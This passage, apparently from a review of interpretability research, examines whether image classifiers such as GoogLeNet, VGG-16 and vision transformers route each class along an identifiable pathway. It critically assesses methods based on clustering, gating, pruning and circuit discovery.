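In GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, an early layer had no unit specific to wheeled vehicles, but a later one did. Shape, pose and background often distinguished whole groups. Combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, and background helped to distinguish fishes and geological formations. Classes from many groups shared colours and some textures. Some units that detected the pose of vehicles also responded strongly to mammals. No unit responded much more strongly to the group "devices"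 than to classes outside it, so the classes in a WordNet category need not share a feature in the network.

The strawberry results come close to the readable list of features that a class pathway is supposed to provide. The four most relevant units in the later layer responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and roughly triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and greyscale pictures of strawberries did not activate the red unit, and the network often misclassified them. This suggests that the network relied on colour, but removing colour from a picture changes many units at once, so it is a less precise test than ablating the red unit alone.

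Other classes had no single list of units that all their members activated. Different kinds of mushroom, or cut and whole apples, could activate different units and still lead to the same output unit, because the last layers of a network can combine alternative features. As in the Random Hierarchy Model, the members of such a class are certain to share only the last part of the route.

Alsallakh and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer. Early layers separated broad groups nearly as well as the output layer did, while single classes needed the later layers. The exceptions were a few visually simple classes, such as ping-pong balls, which were easier to classify from GoogLeNet's intermediate layers than from its output. The order from broad to narrow classes agrees with what Doimo and colleagues found, but it is different from a hierarchy of edges, parts and objects. Textures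 and backgrounds may be enough to separate animals from artefacts, without any detector of animal parts.

Training a network to follow the broad-to-narrow order can make it more accurate. Alsallakh and colleagues trained the early layers of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to recognise broad groups as an additional task. The share of pictures whose correct class was missing from the network's top five answers fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. The researchers removed the extra parts after training, so the final network was no larger. This result doesn't show how closely a network follows the order without the additional training.

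In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for the same class hierarchy in learned features instead of single units. They studied DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the class token at each of its 40 layers. For each feature that responded to several ImageNet classes, they found the smallest WordNet group that included all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that group that it responds to. At layer 24, one feature responded to seven kinds of bird in a group of about 59 classes, a coverage of 0.119.

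At layer 36, 90 of the 12,288 features (less than 1%) completely covered a group of two or more classes. The groups included sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Complete coverage is easiest for small groups. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, for example, so a feature that responds to both and to nothing else gets a perfect score.

In DINOv2's early layers, the class token contained almost no information about the picture. The token starts out the same for every picture and has to collect information from the patches, so the early layers as a whole may still be informative. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that the early layers matched the hierarchy better, but their measurements show the opposite. They did not remove any features, and DINOv2 is not itself an ImageNet classifier, so the work shows how classes are organised but not how a network uses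 that organisation to give an answer.

### Routes traced from pixels

*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* tries to trace a route through the layers directly. Its algorithm spreads the value of each pixel in a picture upwards through the filters of VGG-16, along routes that the network's ReLU and pooling steps leave open. In each layer, the main pathway passes through the channel that receives the largest share of the picture. The main pathways of six CIFAR-10 pictures from one class met at some shallow layers, such as the third and eighth of the 18 that the algorithm follows. The pathways of pictures from different classes did not meet in this way.

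Six pictures are too few to establish a class pathway, and under the expected hierarchy they would agree mostly in the deep layers. One of the channels the six pictures shared responded to their backgrounds. The algorithm also adds 1 to every weight, so a connection with a weight of −0.5 counts as +0.5. The routes it finds can therefore include connections that reduce the next unit's activation in the real network.

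The same work altered pictures very slightly to make VGG-16 misclassify them, for instance by labelling a deer as an airplane. Across 400 such cases, the altered pictures' recorded pathways through all the layers differed more from those of real pictures of the predicted class than the original pictures' pathways did. Two pictures can therefore be assigned the same class without having similar pathways.

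### Paths as sequences of clusters

*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) simplifies each layer before looking for routes. It groups the layer's activations with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, each around an average point called its centre. At each layer, a picture belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its activations. The picture's path is the sequence of these clusters from layer to layer.

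This was tested on a small network that classified handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy, using 30 clusters in its second layer and 15 in its third. Nearly all the zeros reached the same cluster in the third layer, but they came mainly from four clusters in the second, which contained 27.0%, 24.9%, 23.2% and 22.2% of them (97.3% in total). Each of these four paths corresponded to a different style of writing. Most other digits had two or three main paths. A few unusual digits took rare paths, such as the 0.14% of zeros that went through a cluster of mostly sixes.

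In a network that labelled attributes of celebrities' faces, pictures with hats came from clusters of different kinds of face and mostly met in one late cluster. Pictures with rosy cheeks came mainly from two late clusters, which differed by hair colour. İrsoy and Alpaydın also followed a network that read the movements of a pen one step at a time. Early on, the digits 2, 3 and 7 were all in one cluster because they begin with a similar stroke. The sevens left it when the pen moved far enough down, and the threes separated from the twos later. These paths make intuitive sense, but they run through time, whereas the paths in an image classifier run through its layers.

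Kroeger and Bindschaedler's *Cluster Paths* builds on this method and adds four measures of the results. It clusters only a few chosen layers. In the measures below, L is the number of these layers and K₁ to K_L are their numbers of clusters.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Complexity | K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L |
| Purity of a path | pictures of its most common class / all pictures on the path |
| Agreement of two paths | 1 − (number of layers where they differ / L) |
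| Faithfulness | share of pictures for which g(path) = f(picture) |

Complexity is the number of possible paths. Purity for a whole dataset is the average over paths, weighted by the number of pictures on each. The paths 2→5→1 and 2→5→3 have an agreement of 2/3. In the last formula, f is the network and g is the second model, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that predicts the network's answer from the path. Kroeger and Bindschaedler generally choose the smallest number of clusters beyond which faithfulness improves little.

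The test with coloured patches on cats and dogs used four layers with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. Three of the 24 possible paths contained 9,997 of the 10,000 pictures. One was the path for red-patched cats. Another had 4,578 pictures, of which 4,526 were dogs and 4,576 had a blue patch. The third had 847 pictures with patches of assorted colours, split almost equally between cats and dogs. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the patch colours, purity fell along with accuracy, from 0.96 to 0.54.

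The network was the same and still sorted pictures by colour when purity dropped. The pictures with activations closest to those of a red-patched picture still had red patches more than 90% of the time. Purity fell because the colours no longer matched the class labels. It measures how well paths match labels, so it depends on the choice of pictures as well as on the network.

### Paths for hair colour

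A harder test used pictures of celebrities' faces in five classes: bald, black hair, blond hair, brown hair and grey hair. With five clusters in each of four layers, there were 625 possible paths. A sample of 10,000 pictures followed only 131 of them, and 93% of the pictures followed one of the 40 most common.

Clusters from the last layer alone gave a faithfulness of 71%. Adding the three earlier layers raised it to 81%. Increasing the number of clusters in the last layer to 10 gave 88%, and 15 gave about 90%, with little improvement beyond that. The three earlier layers alone gave 78%.

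Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the increase from 71% to 81% as evidence that the earlier layers provide significant context about the decision. But the last layer in this test consists of the five class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score, so the exact scores would determine every answer. Clustering discards part of this information, and the earlier clusters help the random forest recover some of it. The earlier layers affect the network's answer only through the five scores, so the increase isn't evidence that the particular route to those scores matters.

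Small changes to a picture often changed its path. The harshest test combined rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the picture's width and height, and changes in size of up to 10%. Path agreement was then 77.4%, so the cluster changed in nearly one of the four layers on average. Accuracy was 90.4%. Since it was 100% for unaltered pictures, it evidently measures how often the network kept its original answer. Shifts had the largest effect, reducing agreement to 80.6% on their own. This may be partly because the lowest of the four layers was a map of positions, in which moving a feature changes the activations even if the feature stays the same.

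Random noise had a similar effect at moderate levels. At a noise level of 0.25, agreement was 90% and accuracy 93%, but at levels of 0.5 and above, agreement fell below 40% while accuracy was still 73%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an advantage, because a change of path could give early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. It gives less support to the idea that a path explains the answer, since the network gave many pictures the same answer after their path had changed.

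They also used rare paths to detect pictures unlike those in the training data. For this test, they replaced each layer's activations with six summary statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and used a different clustering method. A random familiar picture ranked as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one about 97% of the time for each of three networks. For the CIFAR-10 network, the three older methods they tried reached 72% to 79%. This suggests that familiar pictures tend to take common paths, but it doesn't test whether pictures of one class take the same path.

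The pictures on a path often had something visible in common. One path for grey hair had pictures of men in formal suits, while another had tinted pictures of both men and women. Two paths for blond hair differed mainly in the background, which was warm and earthy on one and plain black or white on the other. The network may have used suits and backgrounds to judge hair colour, or it may have encoded them without using them. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that the paths are only correlational, so deciding between these possibilities would require changing something inside the network, as Wang and colleagues do with their gates.

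### 28,712 paths for 1,000 classes

Kroeger and Bindschaedler's largest experiment used a ViT trained on ImageNet. They took 150,000 pictures, about 150 from each of the 1,000 classes, and clustered the activations in three of the ViT's blocks and in the final class scores. With 20 clusters in each block and 100 for the scores, there were 800,000 possible paths. The pictures followed 28,712 of them. The 100 most common paths contained 17% of the pictures, and the 1,000 most common contained 47%.

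If every class had its own single path, 1,000 paths would contain all the pictures. Kroeger and Bindschaedler don't report paths class by class, but their counts limit how often pictures of the same class can share a path. Each path occurs in at least one class, so a class must have at least 29 different paths on average. The most common paths of the 1,000 classes number at most 1,000, and no 1,000 paths together contain more than 47% of the pictures. On average, then, at most 47% of a class's pictures follow its most common path, and the true share could be much lower.

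The busiest paths can't belong to single classes either, because the top 100 averaged about 255 pictures each and a class had only about 150. Many paths were very rare, and those outside the top 1,000 averaged fewer than three pictures each.

These numbers depend heavily on the number of clusters. With one cluster per layer, all 150,000 pictures would share a single path, and with enough clusters each would have its own. The numbers also depend on how many layers the path covers. If 80% of a class's pictures fell into the same cluster in each of four layers, and the layers varied independently, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, would share the whole path. Few of a class's pictures may therefore share a whole path even when most fall into the same cluster in each layer. The final 100 clusters are also too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have its own, so some of the mixing of classes comes from the settings.

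Some differences between paths probably have little to do with recognising a class. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to describe the differences between groups of pictures whose paths differed in only one layer. Its labels for clusters in the first block included "cool blue hues" and "objects on white backdrop", while those for the final scores included "slender crawling insects" and "green coiled snakes". Two pictures of cats on sofas of different colours might fall into different clusters at the first block but share the last part of their paths, as the four styles of zero did.

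K-means also produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the activations form natural groups. Doimo and colleagues found a single cloud in the lower layers of ResNet-152, which k-means would divide fairly arbitrarily. Clusters and probes can disagree even where groups exist. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023), how well clusters matched classes in a ResNet-50 varied by layer and did not fully follow probe accuracy.

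The ImageNet result therefore rules out one complete path per class at these settings, but the members of a class may still share part of a route. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report neither purity nor faithfulness for this network, and they don't show how the counts change with the number of clusters. A better test would measure how often two pictures of the same class share a cluster in each layer, compare this with the rate for two pictures of different classes, and repeat both measurements with different numbers of clusters.

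## Sub-networks that preserve a prediction

Researchers switch off parts of a network to find out which of the recorded activations produce an answer. They look for a small sub-network that gives the same answer when the rest of the network is switched off, and they treat this sub-network as the pathway.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives formulas for several properties of such a sub-network. Let E be the set of all connections in the network and C the subset that forms the sub-network. Sufficiency is the accuracy with only C active. The test of necessity is the accuracy with C removed, which should be low. Minimality is the fraction |C|/|E|. A sub-network can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance if the network has another route to the same answer.

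### Gates fitted to one picture

Wang and colleagues fit their gates to one picture at a time, with a method they call distillation guided routing. Each gate λ is a number that can't be negative and that multiplies the output of its channel. A gate of 0 switches the channel off, a gate of 1 leaves it alone, and a larger gate amplifies it. All gates start at 1, and an algorithm then adjusts them to reduce

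loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σₖ |λₖ|

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability with the gates in place. The first term grows as the gated network's probabilities move away from the original ones. The second is a penalty on open gates, with γ set to 0.05.

In each of 30 iterations, the algorithm runs the picture through the gated network, calculates how the loss would change with each gate, and moves every gate a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It resets negative gates to zero. At the end it keeps the gates that gave the lowest loss while the network's top answer was still the original one. The weights never change. The algorithm doesn't use the correct label, so it also finds a pathway when the network's original answer is wrong.

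The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels, of which about 570 (13.5%) stayed open. The correct class was among the gated network's top five answers for 88.5% of pictures, compared with 90.0% for the intact network. A simpler method repeatedly removed the 2% of channels with the weakest activations until the answer changed, at which point 89% of the channels were left. Part of the difference may arise because the gates can rise above 1 and make up for missing channels.

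Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critical channels are necessary. In the intact network, they switched off the 1% of each picture's critical channels that had the largest gates, only about six per picture. Accuracy fell by 33.84 percentage points, from 70.8% to 37.0%. Switching off all the critical channels reduced accuracy almost to zero. The gates evidently identify channels that matter for the particular picture, although switching off six other strongly active channels for comparison would have shown how unusual these six are.

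To see whether pictures of one class have similar gates, they clustered the gates of 50,000 pictures separately in each layer. The clusters matched the classes better in later layers, and by the tenth of the 13 layers the classes were fairly distinct. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the algorithm fits the gates to preserve the network's answer, so two pictures with the same answer have nearly the same target. Close to the output, the channels that support a class depend largely on the weights of that class's output unit, whatever the picture looks like.

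The gates also divided images of a single class into groups. One group of tench images showed the fish from the side, and another showed squatting anglers holding their catch. A third contained images that were hard to classify, including a rotated one. Bald eagle images included a group of heads and a group of single birds perching against a clear background. Crowd workers found these groups more consistent than groups based on plain activations. Like the four styles of handwritten zero, the groups suggest that a class has several typical routes through the network.

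Wang and colleagues also tested pictures with tiny alterations that made VGG-16 misclassify them. When they altered a picture of a tabby cat so that the network answered "car wheel", the gates in the low layers remained similar to those for the original picture. In higher layers, the gates became less like the original's and more like those for real car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat", the change was hard to see because the two kinds of cat have similar gates.

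*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* reported that altered pictures do not follow the route of the class they are mistaken for. The two findings are compatible because that paper compared routes through all the layers, while the gates converge only in the higher ones. The mismatch between low and high layers also helps detect altered pictures. Detectors trained on one picture per class, and given only the gates, ranked a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random real one about 88% to 90% of the time.

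### A class path that accepts too much

*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* looks for one sub-network per class instead of one per picture. It scores each filter (channel) in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the filter's average activation for pictures of the class by the size of the effect that a small change in its output has on the class score. The method keeps the 52 highest-scoring of the 512 filters in each of the last six convolutional layers, and all of the lower layers. It sets the constants in the output layer to zero and doesn't retrain anything.

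On average, the sub-network for a class accepted 98.6% of the pictures that belonged to the class and 11.0% of those that didn't. The acceptance rate for pictures that belonged ranged from 95% for cats to 100% for several classes. The research describes the paths of different classes as almost exclusive. This is at least possible, since ten sets of 52 filters total 520, only slightly more than the 512 in a layer.

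Accepting 11.0% of pictures from other classes is a bigger problem than it looks, because most pictures come from those classes. With ten classes of equal size, the sub-network's correct acceptances make up 0.1 × 0.986 = 0.0986 of all pictures, and its false acceptances make up 0.9 × 0.110 = 0.099. Only about half of the accepted pictures therefore belong to the class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same rates would reduce that share to less than one in a hundred.

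The average also doesn't show which other pictures the path accepts. A cat path that accepted every dog and nothing else from the other nine classes would have an error rate of one in nine, or 11.1%. Such a path would detect cats and dogs but leave out whatever the full network uses to tell them apart.

### Units that were silent before pruning

The earlier example with inputs of +1 and −2 showed that pruning can preserve a prediction by activating units that were inactive in the intact network. This was Khakzar and colleagues' main objection to pathways found by pruning, and their algorithm shows how extensively it can happen.

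The algorithm estimates the effect of removing each unit by

s = |a · ∂Φ/∂a|

where a is the unit's activation, Φ is the class score, and ∂Φ/∂a is the rate at which the score changes with the activation. A silent unit has a = 0 and therefore s = 0, so an ordinary pruning algorithm would remove it first. This one deliberately spares the silent units. It removes the active units with the lowest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. Each removal can wake units that were silent, and these can take over the job of holding up the class score.

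As a result, 69% of the units in the final sub-networks had been silent in the intact VGG-16. Such a high share is possible when the goal is to preserve an answer with few units, but it is not typical of practical methods. For the gates of Wang and colleagues, the share was only about 8%. Their choice to start every gate at 1 was important, because gates that started at random values ended up much further from the units that were originally active.

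Khakzar and colleagues then restricted the network to 2% of its units and generated images that maximised the class score. For a photograph of figs, most of the pruned sub-networks produced noise-like images. The exceptions were those found with gates that started at 1. The researchers acknowledge that these sub-networks roughly contain the critical units, which would explain why Wang's team found meaningful pathways. The objection is therefore strong against defining a pathway as any sub-network that preserves the prediction, but much weaker against the Wang team's results.

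The argument also depends on treating inactive units as irrelevant. Khakzar and colleagues support this with the Shapley value, which is a unit's average effect when it joins each possible subset of the other units in its layer. If a unit's output is already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. But a network may answer "cat" and not "truck" partly because its wheel detector is inactive. Setting the detector to its typical activation instead of zero could reveal this by raising the truck score. The argument works for features that are present and support the answer, but not for absent features whose presence would have supported another class.

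### Selection by contribution

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues select the units that contribute most to the class score in the intact network. One of their two estimates of a unit's contribution is the same formula s as above, which is a Taylor approximation: it assumes that the score keeps changing at its current rate while the activation falls to zero. The other is the integrated gradient

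c = a · ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa)/∂a dα

which multiplies the activation by the average rate of change as the activations rise from zero (α = 0) to their actual values (α = 1).

The two can differ even for a single unit. Suppose the class score is ReLU(a − 1) and the activation a is 3. Removing the unit would reduce the score from 2 to 0, so the true effect is 2. The score's rate of change at a = 3 is 1, so the Taylor estimate is 3 × 1 = 3. This rate is 0 when a is below 1 and 1 when a is above 1, so its average between a = 0 and a = 3 is 2/3. The integrated gradient is therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the true effect. For a whole layer, the integrated gradients add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with that layer at zero. Computing them took 50 steps per picture, compared with one for the Taylor estimate.

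Both methods give silent units a contribution of zero, so every unit in the pathway is on. Khakzar and colleagues use this to prove that the pathway is locally linear. They freeze each unit outside the pathway at its value for the picture x and let only the units inside respond to changes in the pixels. A unit whose input to ReLU is z can't switch off until the picture has moved about |z|/‖∇z‖, where ‖∇z‖ is how steeply z changes with the pixels. A ReLU network is affine wherever none of its units switch, so the frozen network is affine within a ball around x whose radius is the smallest of these distances.

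The proof guarantees only that the radius is above zero, so it could be tiny. The intact network also has such a ball, unless some unit's sum is exactly zero. The frozen units still supply their constant outputs, so the theorem describes the whole network with most of its units frozen, not the pathway alone.

The slopes of the affine function give each pixel a score, and Khakzar and colleagues call the resulting map the pathway gradient. In one of their three tests, replacing the network's weights with random ones changed the maps, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. In another, they deleted the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change is better, and on ImageNet the pathway gradient scored 0.010, compared with 0.041 for integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels.

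The most demanding test deleted the pixels ranked most important from CIFAR-10 images and trained new networks on what remained. The new networks should do badly if the ranking is right. The area under their accuracy curve was 0.574 for the pathway maps and 0.741 for the pixel method. Grad-CAM, an older method that makes heat maps from a layer's channels without selecting a pathway, did about as well as the pathway maps, with 0.009 in the deletion test on ImageNet and 0.584 in this one. The pathway maps are good at finding important pixels, but a method without pathways can match them, so they are weak evidence that the network reaches its answer through the selected units.

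### Pathways that transfer between pictures

Pathways fitted to single pictures vary widely within a class. Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, compared them in VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10. They report that pathways within a class overlap by an average of 22% for routing gates and about 19% for contributions. This may be partly because they count each position in a channel's map as a separate unit, so a dog on the left of a picture and a dog on the right use different units even if the same channels respond.

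Lin and colleagues' own method raised the overlap to 40%. It trains a second network that receives the activations of all layers and produces a mask, which keeps or drops each unit. This network is trained to preserve the original output while keeping few units. To build a path for a class, Lin and colleagues take the masks of some of its pictures and keep the units that appear in more than a set share of those masks, such as 70%. They then apply this shared path to other pictures of the class. In AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the shared path preserved the network's confidence better than those built with the older methods, and using fewer pictures to build it did not make it noticeably worse.

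These results show that a standard mask can work for many pictures of a class, but they don't show that the original network sends those pictures along one route. The second network receives input from the top layers, where the class is easy to identify, and Lin and colleagues designed it to carry that information into the masks for lower layers. It could learn to recognise a dog from the top layers and produce much the same dog mask every time. Lin and colleagues also don't compare the overlap within classes with the overlap between them.

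Some of the numbers are hard to accept. The reported overlap between random masks is 0.00%, although two random masks that each keep a tenth of the units should overlap by about 5%. The intact AlexNet reportedly classifies 99.93% of shrunken ImageNet pictures correctly, while the AlexNet that Alsallakh and colleagues used left the right class out of its top five answers for almost a fifth of full-sized ones. The ImageNet overlaps, which reach 60%, therefore deserve less weight than the CIFAR-10 results.

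### Decision paths for software testing

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, compared how much paths overlap within and between classes. They wanted to measure how thoroughly a set of test pictures exercises a network, much as software testers measure the share of a program's branches that their tests cover. They found the paths by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. The shares in every layer add up to the score. The path takes the units with the largest shares in each layer until their total exceeds a fraction α of the score. If the score is 10, a layer's shares are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and α is 0.7, the path includes only the first two units in that layer.

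In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with α at 0.9, the paths contained an average of 17.9% of the units in each layer. Setting those units to zero changed the prediction for every image, while setting all the others to zero changed it for only 0.1%. The paths were therefore necessary and almost sufficient for the predictions. They were less sufficient in a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, where they contained 41.1% of the units and setting the others to zero changed 12.5% of the predictions.

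The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between two pictures' paths at the settings Xie and colleagues chose for later experiments. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

| Network and pictures | Units in path | Within a class | Between classes | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 12.8% | 62.8% | 39.1% | 7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 67.1% | 32.0% | 10% |
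| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 47.8% | 30.0% | 13% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 54.9% | 32.2% | 26% |

Pictures of one class clearly share more of their paths than pictures of different classes. But relevance propagation starts from the output unit of the predicted class, so paths for the same class start at the same unit, which must account for some of the difference. Wide paths also hide differences between classes. When Xie and colleagues set α to 1 for the ImageNet network, the paths included 98.8% of the units, and the overlap was 99.9% within classes and 97.9% between them.

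They also merged the paths for each class into one. In the CIFAR-10 network, they kept the units that appeared in more than 80% of a class's paths, which came to 10.8% of an average layer. Setting these units to zero changed 98.8% of the answers, while setting all the others to zero changed only 4.3%. This is strong evidence that a small, fixed set of units can produce the right answer for nearly a whole class. But the test for each class used only the training pictures that had supplied the path and that the network had assigned to that class, so a sub-network that answered "dog" to every picture would pass the test for dogs.

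Classes could also contain distinct groups of paths. Xie and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 class into seven clusters and found that paths overlapped by 70% within a cluster but by only 32% between clusters of the same class, which is also the overlap between different classes. The overlap for whole classes was 67%. If these figures are plain averages over pairs of pictures, about nine in ten pairs from the same class must also be from the same cluster. Most classes would then have one main path and a few small groups of pictures with very different ones.

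The measure used for software testing is the number of different degrees of similarity to the merged paths that a set of pictures produces. It generally rose when Xie and colleagues replaced some correctly classified pictures with misclassified ones, which suggests that misclassified pictures tend to produce unusual paths. In sets of 100 pictures, its correlation with the variety of the network's answers averaged 0.61 over four networks but was close to zero for VGG-16.

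### Sub-networks that outperform the whole

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) pruned individual connections instead of whole units. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes, they scored every connection by its contribution to the output unit and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They introduced a metric, circuit substitution accuracy, to measure how well the remaining circuit performed the output unit's original function. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on this metric.

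Removing connections often improved the result. At its peak, the median circuit reached 188% of the unpruned value with 13.3% of the connections. Andrade and colleagues suggest that pathways for different classes inhibit one another in the full network, so isolating one removes the interference. But this inhibition is part of how the full network chooses between classes, so a circuit without it leaves out part of the explanation.

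The circuits for different classes shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections, depending on the pair. If two classes share 99% of their connections, the difference between them must be in the remaining 1% or in the strength of the activations.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, found a similar peak in newer networks. They were concerned that a class circuit can change substantially when researchers use slightly different example pictures to find it. Their method removes each example with a probability of 60%, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the channels that it can be confident would appear in more than 95% of such circuits. They prove that the choice of these channels would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. If τ is the 95% threshold and p is the 60% probability, that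 number is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋ = ⌊log 0.55 / log 0.6⌋ = 1

so in the main picture experiments the guarantee covers one added, removed or exchanged picture. Larger example sets can support stronger guarantees.

They tested whether a class's circuit was sufficient on its own by setting all channels outside it to zero, using 100 ImageNet classes. In ResNet-101, the full network classified 78% of the pictures correctly. The best ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels, and the certified circuits reached 95% with 34%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Accuracy rose with the size of the circuit up to a point and then fell.

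These figures are weaker evidence about the full network. The measure applies each circuit only to pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. It doesn't count wrongly accepted pictures, whose 11.0% rate exposed the weakness of the CIFAR-10 paths. The circuits are also right so much more often than the full network that they can't be preserving its predictions. They must disagree with it on at least 17% of ImageNet pictures and at least 87% of ImageNet-A pictures.

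Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of misleading features. For digital watches, the certified circuit dropped channels that responded mainly to hands and wrists and kept those that responded to watch faces. This may well make the circuit a better detector of watches. But if hands influence the full network's answer, an explanation of that answer has to include them.

### What takes the place of the removed parts

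Setting a unit to zero can put a network into a state that no real picture would produce. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, avoid this in vision transformers by pairing each picture with a copy in which an image-editing program has replaced the object with plausible background. Connections inside the circuit carry activations from the original picture, and all others carry activations from the edited one. To find the circuit, the researchers remove connections one at a time and keep each removal that reduces the correct class's lead little or not at all.

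The circuits for single classes preserved the networks' accuracy and were up to ten times sparser than circuits from earlier methods. Using edited pictures tests sufficiency better than setting channels to zero, because the rest of the network behaves as it would for a real scene without the object. However, a picture edited to remove a fish still contains the water, so information about water reaches the output through connections outside the circuit. A fish circuit could therefore omit the background even if the network relies on it.

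Testing a circuit by its connections is also stricter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this test with a looser one, in which a component with one selected outgoing connection may use all its other outgoing connections. Those connections carry extra information, so the same circuit can appear more accurate under the looser test.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) asked whether a circuit that matches the full network on sample pictures also matches it on nearly identical ones. They tested small image networks for four datasets with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input in a given range. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits found in the usual way stayed close to the full network's scores for all tiny changes to the input. The values given to the removed units mattered too. On CIFAR-10, 46% of circuits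 found by setting those units to zero, and 33% of those found by setting them to average values, stayed close to the full network's scores when the values varied within a realistic range.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad input in the range makes a circuit fail, even if the circuit matches the network almost everywhere else. When Hadad and colleagues instead required a proof before each removal, every circuit passed the test for changes to the input, and the circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, so they kept to small networks.

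### Several sufficient answers

Even a perfect test of sufficiency may not identify a single pathway. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and the last always outputs 0. Each matching pair cancels out, so the network outputs x₂.

The component that outputs x₂ is enough by itself. So is the combination of one component that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ XOR x₂, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. Both sub-networks give the right answer for every possible input, neither contains an unnecessary part, and they have no component in common. Selecting the smallest sub-network would pick out the single component, but the full network uses all six components in the same way.

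*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which concerns language models, uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits preserve performance on the same task but have little overlap. If image classifiers have this property, low overlap between pathways is ambiguous. Two cat pictures could have different pathways even though the network processed them in the same way, because the search found a different sufficient sub-network for each.

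## Circuits of learned features

Circuits of learned features are meant to show what the parts of a network represent and how they combine. A small sub-network that preserves a prediction shows only which parts are enough to produce it.

### Wheels, windows and a car

In 2020, Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims: features are the basic elements of a neural network, weights connect them into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their examples came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, whose individual units they had studied by hand for thousands of hours.

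One unit in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each position it covers, so its weights show where a feature has to be as well as how much it counts. The car unit responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. This comes close to what a class pathway should provide, because the network's weights show both the parts and their positions.

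Anyone who understands a circuit like this should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, so that understanding can be tested. Olah and colleagues tested theirs for units that detect curves by setting all the weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They describe no such test for the car unit.

The circuit also becomes harder to read in the next layer, where the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs instead of passing it to another car unit. Olah and colleagues suggest that this superposition saves units and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Following single units would therefore lead from wheels and windows to a car and then to a group of dog detectors. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them could reflect any of 25 connections between features.

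Another of their circuits shows that a network can recognise one kind of object by two routes. Over three layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate, mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Units above them respond to both orientations. Two pictures of the same dog could therefore activate different pathways in the middle layers but the same units higher up. A list of the features that fired would not show the inhibition, which helps the network tell the two orientations apart.

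### Concepts found by clustering

Later methods automate the search. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds one graph per class from 50 pictures. It starts at the highest chosen layer and divides each picture into regions with similar activations. It then subdivides each region using the activations of the next layer down, and so on. To find concepts, it cuts out every region, sets the rest of the picture to zero, enlarges the region and runs it through the network again. K-means groups the resulting activations, and the centre of each cluster counts as a concept.

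To score a link, they train a linear classifier to separate regions of the earlier concept from random pictures. This gives a direction v in the earlier layer. For each region x of the later concept, they calculate whether a small step along v would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is

e = (regions for which the step helps) / (all regions of the later concept)

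The published formula lacks a minus sign that this description requires, but the intended meaning is clear. The score measures how often the earlier concept helps, not how much. If the concept helped every region only slightly, the link would still have the maximum strength of 1.

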